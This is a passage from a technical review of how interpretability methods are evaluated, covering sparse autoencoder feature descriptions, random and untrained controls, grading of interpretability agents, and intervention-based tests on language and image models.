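| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little difference |
| FMS | How well a trained predictor can link features to concepts | Little difference on birds, lower on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar in the autoencoder | Higher |

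Only the matching score and TAPAScore reliably separated trained from untrained autoencoders. MS is the monosemanticity score that also disagreed with the simulation score in Chiaburu and colleagues' comparison. The other three scores' failure to separate trained from untrained autoencoders reliably is a good reason not to use them as evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts. It is weaker evidence against using them for their intended purposes. For example, random weights can keep similar images close together, so a high CKNNA score for an untrained autoencoder may well be correct. The comparison of trained and untrained autoencoders didn't include any method that scores a written description.

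#### Larger autoencoders

Adding features often improved the matching score without improving TAPAScore. For the TopK design, trained on CLIP's numbers for birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, TAPAScore eventually fell for three of the four designs. This may be because a larger autoencoder has more features that happen to accompany a concept, and subtracting the untrained score corrects only for chance matches.

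Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size depends on the model and the design. With DINOv2, the decline was usually milder, and one design had its highest TAPAScores on birds at the largest sizes. For two designs, larger autoencoders also reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately, which suggests the collection was too small to train them well. The results are therefore weak evidence about autoencoders with tens of thousands of features trained on millions of images.

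### Random features and shuffled descriptions

Researchers can run controls without any labelled concepts. The common ones rule out different explanations for a high score:

| Control | What changes | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | A random direction replaces the feature in the same network | Training the autoencoder was not needed to get the score |
| Untrained network | Random values replace the network's weights | The data alone produce patterns that are easy to describe |
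| Shuffled descriptions | Each feature gets a description written for another | The judge can do well without a correct description |

#### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked words activated the features. For the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, but for the smallest model they scored lower.

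The descriptions of features from the random copies could still be correct, because those features tended to be active on just one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words. In another control, the researchers replaced the numbers for each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, so that no consistent pattern remained. The scores then fell almost to chance, which is evidence that the scoring responds to real patterns.

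With images, too, a random weighted sum of pixel colours might respond mostly to blue, and "blue" would then be an accurate description that deserves its high score. A good score on a random feature therefore shows that such scores are not evidence that the network has learned a concept. To check whether the scoring is at fault, researchers need to shuffle the descriptions among features, ideally similar ones.

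#### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They trained three versions with limits on either A, the weights that determine when each feature activates, or D, the directions that the features add to the reconstruction:

- In one, D stayed at its random starting values.
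- In another, each direction in D could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the third, A stayed at its random starting values.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each autoencoder from texts that activated them. A second copy of the model then used each description to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. With one common autoencoder design, average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.88 for the version with restricted changes to D. The restricted versions also scored close to the ordinary ones on several other standard tests. The researchers conclude that these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they don't reject sparse autoencoders in general.

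The restriction behind the score of 0.88 is looser than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. But if r is a feature's random start and t is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, training could reach

0.8r + 0.6t

This keeps a similarity of 0.8 with r and has one of 0.6 with t, so the version could learn a lot about t. It could also change A freely, and A determines when a feature activates, which is what the descriptions are about.

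The score did drop for features with random activation patterns. When A itself was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). The ordinary autoencoders also did significantly better than the restricted ones on two of the other tests, which didn't involve descriptions, in about two thirds of the comparisons. The study still shows that an average of 0.90 means little without a control, especially when all the inactive texts are random.

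The evidence for images is thinner. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared pictures that activate trained and random autoencoder features in CLIP. Some of the trained features in two layers looked clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The researchers didn't score any descriptions of the features.

Klotz and colleagues found a much clearer difference for image models, but their test was harder to pass. A random feature may respond to something describable, but it is unlikely to respond to one of the labelled concepts and stop responding when an editor removes only that concept. They also compared trained autoencoders with completely untrained ones. It would be useful to know whether TAPAScore also separates ordinary autoencoders from the partly random versions.

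### Grading against published explanations

Published analyses by human experts could also serve as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this approach using six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components in a language model that carry out a task together. One such task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

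Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could look at which words the component attended to, what the model was about to predict at each layer, and how the output changed when it replaced the component's activity with activity from another text. After several rounds of experiments, it described the component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the researchers found several problems with this way of grading:

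- The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test on 150 other texts, that word got the most attention only 42% of the time.
- Grading only the final answer ignores how the agent reached it. Claude scored about as well when it simply read a fixed set of results, although only the agent could test its hypotheses.
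- The model may remember the publication. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the components of the circuit for the "Mary and John" task and say what each one does. The agent's descriptions gave little sign of this, because they mostly used different terms and contained mistakes.

The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to see how much it relied on memory. Accuracy barely changed with moderate mixing but fell sharply when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. So the agent was using the evidence, though memory may have helped when the evidence was only partly reliable.

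Well-known image features could cause the same problem. An explainer's training data may mention InceptionV1's curve detectors, so a correct description of one is weak evidence that the explainer can interpret unfamiliar features.

#### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no published answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers measured this change for every pair of attention heads in a circuit. They then used these distances to score each grouping. For a component whose average distance is d₁ to the rest of its own group and d₂ to the nearest other group, the score is:

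(d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on five of the tasks, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. Groupings with higher scores usually agreed more closely with the experts' groupings, but for one circuit score and agreement were almost unrelated. The method tests only whether components belong together, so a coherent group could still have the wrong description. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

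#### Circuits that nobody has published

A later benchmark avoids the memory problem by again using networks with built-in answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, so the roles of the networks' 163 components were also known. They left out the "Mary and John" task because an agent might remember it.

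Agents based on four models chose the right role from five options for 67% to 79% of the components, while always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The agents' written descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The weakest model was only 12 points behind the best at choosing roles, but its descriptions scored less than half as well. Two other language models graded the descriptions, and their grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample (a kappa of 0.76).

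### Features without a human name

Failure on known cases is a good reason to distrust a method, but success is weaker evidence in its favour because known cases are usually easier. Researchers can only plant a fault or label a concept that they can name, and those names are often short. Klotz and colleagues can't match a feature to a concept that nobody labelled. They suspect that some unmatched features respond to backgrounds or simple patterns that still matter to the network, but they haven't tested this.

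Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data by mixing 3,200 known directions, then tested whether four autoencoder designs could recover them. When every direction was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. On a real language model, partly random versions of TopK performed nearly as well as the ordinary version, as they did for the other designs, so TopK's near-perfect result in the easiest simulation was a poor guide to its performance on real data.

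Researchers can still use known cases to imitate a feature without a name. In Klotz and colleagues' collections, for example, a researcher could remove "striped breast" from the list of concepts and run the matching again. The program should then report that nothing fits the features it previously matched to "striped breast". If it labels them "spotted breast" with high confidence instead, it will probably also give wrong names to features that have none. For written descriptions, a researcher could build a feature that responds to either of two unrelated attributes, such as a striped breast or a red bill. No single word covers both, but the researcher would still know which photographs should activate the feature.

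## Does knowing what triggers a feature tell us what it does?

Suppose every test confirms that "dog in snow" describes what activates a feature. We still don't know how the feature affects the classifier's answer. It might raise the score for "husky", because most snowy dogs in the training photographs were huskies, or for "sled", because dogs in snow often pull one. It might also change no score at all. If it does raise the score for "sled", then "sled" correctly describes what the feature does, even though a sled without a dog doesn't activate it.

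In a sparse autoencoder, the trigger depends on the weights A, and the effect depends on the feature's direction d, which comes from D. If the network's only remaining step is to calculate category scores as weighted sums, the feature adds this amount to a category's score:

a × (w · d)

A feature in the final layer adds a(w · d) to a category's score, where a is the feature's activation, d is the vector it adds to the layer's output per unit of activation, and w is the category's list of weights. If a is 2 and w · d is 0.9 for "husky", the feature raises the husky score by 1.8. If w · d is zero for every category, the feature has no effect however strongly it activates. Researchers can't work out d from the images that activate the feature. In earlier layers, a feature's effect also depends on later computations and can vary between images, so researchers measure it by intervention, changing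 the feature and recording how the output changes.

### Swapping values in a language model

In 2023, Huang and colleagues drew this distinction rigorously for language models. They tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. For the first test, they sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation. Huang and colleagues also collected sentences that activated each neuron and checked whether the activating words fitted its explanation.

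Precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. More than a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the explanations missed half of the real ones. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Random pairings of neurons and explanations had an F1 of zero, so the explanations did contain information.

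The second test was an intervention:

1. The model reads "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record a neuron's activation.
2. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

Models spread information about numbers, verbs, times and places over many neurons, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned one of these. They compared the results with those for random groups of the same size. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the most confident explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Only swapping the neurons for numbers changed it more often.

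A third kind of group, made up of neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences, did much better than both. In the first layer, the best fifth of these neurons accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. Knowing what activates a neuron was therefore useful for predicting its effect in these tasks, and much of the failure probably came from inaccurate explanations. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so even an accurate description of one neuron may reveal little about the model's behaviour.

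### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature based on the words it makes a language model more or less likely to produce. The paper uses two methods to find these words. One multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The other raises the feature's activation while the model reads random texts, then lists the words whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini turned each list into a description.

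The researchers tested both these descriptions and ordinary ones based on activating texts in two ways. In the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge then read the description and tried to identify the resulting text among three sets, two of which were written while other, random features were amplified. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

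For one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, while the two kinds based on effects passed 55% and 56% of the time. The best combinations reached about 66%. On the input test, adding either list of words to the activating texts raised the pass rate from about 57% to 67%.

Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of evidence can be about different things. One feature was active on texts about business competition and made words about war more likely. Neither fact alone reveals that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features on which both had passed both tests:

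| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each gives a different part of a fuller account | 23% |
| The effect is a broader version of the trigger | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Length may also have helped, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves suggest. The input test is lenient, and a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

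A feature's effects can also help identify its triggers. The researchers took 1,850 features that had seemed never to activate and wrote prompts for each using words associated with its effects. These prompts activated 576 of the features, which nothing in the original collection of texts had triggered.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that how well a feature's triggers match its effects depends on the layer. They listed the words that each feature's direction promotes, then measured whether those words activated the feature and whether amplifying the feature made the model produce them. Features in early layers tended to score high only on the first measure, and features in late layers only on the second. Amplifying one late-layer feature made the model write about hair, although none of the feature's strongest activations were on the hair-related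 words in its list. A description based on those activations would probably have missed this effect.

The researchers report that discarding features with weak effects made steering two to three times better, but on a standard benchmark, much of that gain comes from comparing their results with an earlier team's. Within their own experiments, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer, but only from 0.387 to 0.470, or about a fifth, in another.

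### Bad descriptions and bad features

A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has no simple meaning. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate these cases for language models with four measures:

- Clarity is high if texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if real texts that contain the concept activate the feature more than real texts that don't.
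- Purity is high if the strongest activations occur only on texts that contain the concept. In this report's terms, it is closer to recall than to precision.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Purity is the average precision when texts are ranked by activation. For faithfulness, the researchers multiply the activation by several factors and record the share of continuations that contain the concept:

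faithfulness = (highest share − share with the feature at zero) / (1 − share with the feature at zero)

If 10% of continuations mention dogs when the feature is set to zero and 28% do at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

The pattern of scores suggests where the fault lies:

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, but high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but imprecise, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" |
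| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is too broad |
| Low purity only | The feature also responds to other things |
| Low faithfulness only | The feature has little effect, or its effect differs from its trigger |

The third pattern is ambiguous, because a polysemantic feature can have high purity if the description names all its triggers. Rewriting the description is a useful check, because if the scores rise, the old description was at least part of the problem. Puri and colleagues did this for a set of sparse autoencoder features by improving the prompt and the preparation of the texts. The new descriptions captured the triggers better, with clarity rising from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. They didn't describe the features' effects any better, as faithfulness stayed at 0.21. Descriptions based on the output weights had a faithfulness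 of 0.29 but a clarity of only 0.38.

The features may be important despite their low faithfulness scores. The formula misses features that suppress a concept, and it leaves out strong effects that the description doesn't mention. For example, the feature that turns business competition into talk of war could score poorly with the description "business competition". But random variation can also raise the score slightly, because the formula picks the best of several settings.

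### Removing a feature from an image classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared hiding what triggers a feature with removing the feature itself. The study used a classifier for 70 families of aircraft and eight features chosen by hand, including ones for landing gear and cabin windows. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches with the highest activations and made three kinds of change:

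| Change | Average fall in the correct category's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |

One feature seemed to respond mainly to rear landing gear, and the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. Setting the feature to zero lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.07 and changed no predictions, which suggests that the classifier hardly relies on it to recognize that aircraft.

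Blurring has a larger effect partly because it removes everything in the area, including what other features respond to. Setting one feature to zero could instead understate the role of the broader concept, as Sharma acknowledges, because similar features may carry the same evidence. Removing all the landing gear features together would better test whether the classifier needs landing gear. The study covers only eight features in one network, so it gives a clear example of the gap but can't establish how common it is.

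Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how interpretability relates to steerability across 65,536 features of CLIP. Their interpretability score measures how well the best label from CLIP-Dissect fits a feature. To score steerability, they set the feature to a fixed value while a vision-language model processed a white image, much as Ferrando and colleagues did to write descriptions. They then compared the model's one-word answer with the label.

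Only 18.8% of the features were above average on both scores. Another 19.9% were above average only on interpretability, and 25.0% only on steerability. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect 17.0% to be above average on both (0.387 × 0.439), so a good label barely predicted whether steering would produce the labelled concept. But the label list had only 1,197 entries, and a feature with a clear effect can get a low steerability score because its label is wrong. The cut-offs are also averages, so these shares don't measure how many features are good enough for a given use.

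### Turning a changed feature back into an image

Gu and colleagues use interventions to make a feature's meaning visible. For one patch, let h be the vision model's list of numbers, z the feature's activation and d its direction. They change h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × d

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 makes it four times as strong. The edit applies only to the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. The edited activations then pass through the rest of the vision model, and a decoder turns the output back into an image. Adding only the change to h keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors from affecting the image.

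The photographs that most strongly activated one bird feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the tail in the reconstructed image became whiter, which supports the more specific description "bright white tail feathers". Changing a feature's activation in this way can also distinguish two features that activate on nearly the same regions, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density.

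The researchers also gave these reconstructions to GPT-5.6-Terra in their two-photograph test. Adding them to strongly and weakly activating examples raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. The benefit was largest for collections of birds and cars, where the differences are subtle.

Much of this benefit disappeared when GPT-5.6-Terra had to put the evidence into words. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, adding reconstructions to both kinds of examples raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model could see the images. With a one-sentence description written from the same images, accuracy was 67.3% without reconstructions and 67.1% with them. The one-sentence description seems to limit accuracy here, so better evidence won't necessarily produce a better short description.

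The researchers also ran each reconstructed image back through the vision model. The activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches, but 87.0% of the time for features of the model's summary of the whole image. To change a whole-image feature, the researchers adjusted a combination of patch features that were both active in the image and influential on that feature.

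Intervening on a feature gives a different kind of evidence for its description, but this method still doesn't measure how the feature affects a classifier's answer. The prediction test is about activations, and the reconstructions show how a decoder renders the feature's direction. A feature could reliably turn a tail white in the picture without affecting the predicted species.

### Describing the evidence for a decision

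TEXTER starts from the classifier's decision. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, designed it to describe the evidence behind a prediction instead of whatever is most visible in the photograph:

1. The program estimates how much each feature contributed to the predicted category's score. It does this by raising all the features gradually from zero and adding up each one's influence along the way.
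2. It generates a synthetic image that strongly activates the six most influential features together.
3. It converts the classifier's numbers for this image into CLIP's format.
4. It compares the result with about 130 candidate phrases and returns the three closest.

For one photograph that the classifier labelled "cat", the older method Text-To-Concept returned "cushions", which were prominent in the picture, while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

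The researchers first checked whether the classifier gave the synthetic images the same label as the original photographs. For an ordinary vision transformer, the labels matched 99% of the time when TEXTER used features from a sparse autoencoder, but only 11% of the time when it used the network's own neurons. For ResNet-50, they matched 83% of the time with autoencoder features and 92% with neurons. This is good evidence that the chosen features push the classifier towards its answer, but it doesn't show whether the text descriptions of those features are accurate.

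To test the words, the researchers measured how similar each method's phrases were to an image, using CLIP. The supplement by Yamauchi and colleagues includes two versions of this comparison. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Images used for scoring | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXTER's synthetic images | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Original photographs | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |

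Each method scores best on the kind of image it uses to choose its phrases. The researchers argue that the synthetic images are the right standard because they represent the classifier's decision, but using them as the standard makes the test partly circular. The researchers acknowledge that these scores don't directly measure whether the phrases describe the evidence the classifier actually uses.

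The candidate phrases also make it easy for a description to sound right, because language models write them after being told the predicted category. Most candidates for "cat" are therefore things people associate with cats. In one case, the classifier mislabeled a water snake as a stick insect, and TEXTER returned "slender antennae". The researchers suggest that the classifier mistook twigs in the background for parts of an insect. Their explanation is plausible, but if editing out the twigs didn't change the prediction, it would probably be wrong.

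### Uses that need only the trigger

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a feature affects the classifier's output. Someone who wants to find photographs of dogs in snow can collect the images that activate the feature. This works if the feature misses few of those photographs and activates on few other images.

Knowing what triggers a feature is enough for some dataset audits. If a snow feature is active on 90% of the husky photographs and 5% of the photographs of other breeds, the collection probably has an imbalance worth checking by eye. But the audit doesn't establish that a classifier trained on these photographs relies on snow. To test that, we would need to change the background or the feature and see whether the classifier's output changes.

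A description of what triggers a feature can also be enough when the user decides what the feature will do next. When researchers used MAIA to choose neurons for the dog-breed classifier, a new final layer determined the neurons' effect, so it no longer mattered how the original network used them.

Huang and colleagues accept that even the inaccurate explanations they tested can help people explore hypotheses. This seems right when a mistake only wastes a little time. The defence is weaker when someone uses a description to decide which feature to delete, or to assure others that a model doesn't rely on a sensitive attribute, because both uses depend on what the feature does.

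### Weaknesses of interventions

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. When Arad and colleagues amplified the hair feature moderately, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair, but with further amplification it only repeated "hair". A test that counts related words could score the repetition highly, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their faithfulness measure doesn't check whether the text makes sense.

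Whether a change raises or lowers a feature can also depend on the strength of the change. Gu and colleagues changed an image's patches in the direction that should most quickly increase a target feature. A small change raised the feature by 180.9 inside the network and by 28.7 after they reconstructed the image and processed it again. With a change three times as large, the internal increase grew to 342.5, but the feature fell by 18.5 after reconstruction. Their method based on sparse features was more stable, raising the feature by 33.9 after reconstruction at the larger strength. A result at one strength is therefore weak evidence, and there is no standard way to choose the strength.

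Steering effects can also vary between inputs and sometimes oppose the intended direction, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). A feature's effect on a blank image may therefore differ from its effect on a photograph. Tests on top-activating images have a similar limit, because those images account for only a small part of a typical neuron's total effect.

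Swapping in a feature's value from another real input, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids extreme activations. For the dogs-in-snow feature, we could photograph the same husky on grass and in snow, then set the feature to its value from the snow photograph while the classifier processes the grass photograph. If the score for "husky" rises, the feature supports that answer at a strength that occurs in real photographs. The network's state is still slightly artificial, because its other features represent grass.
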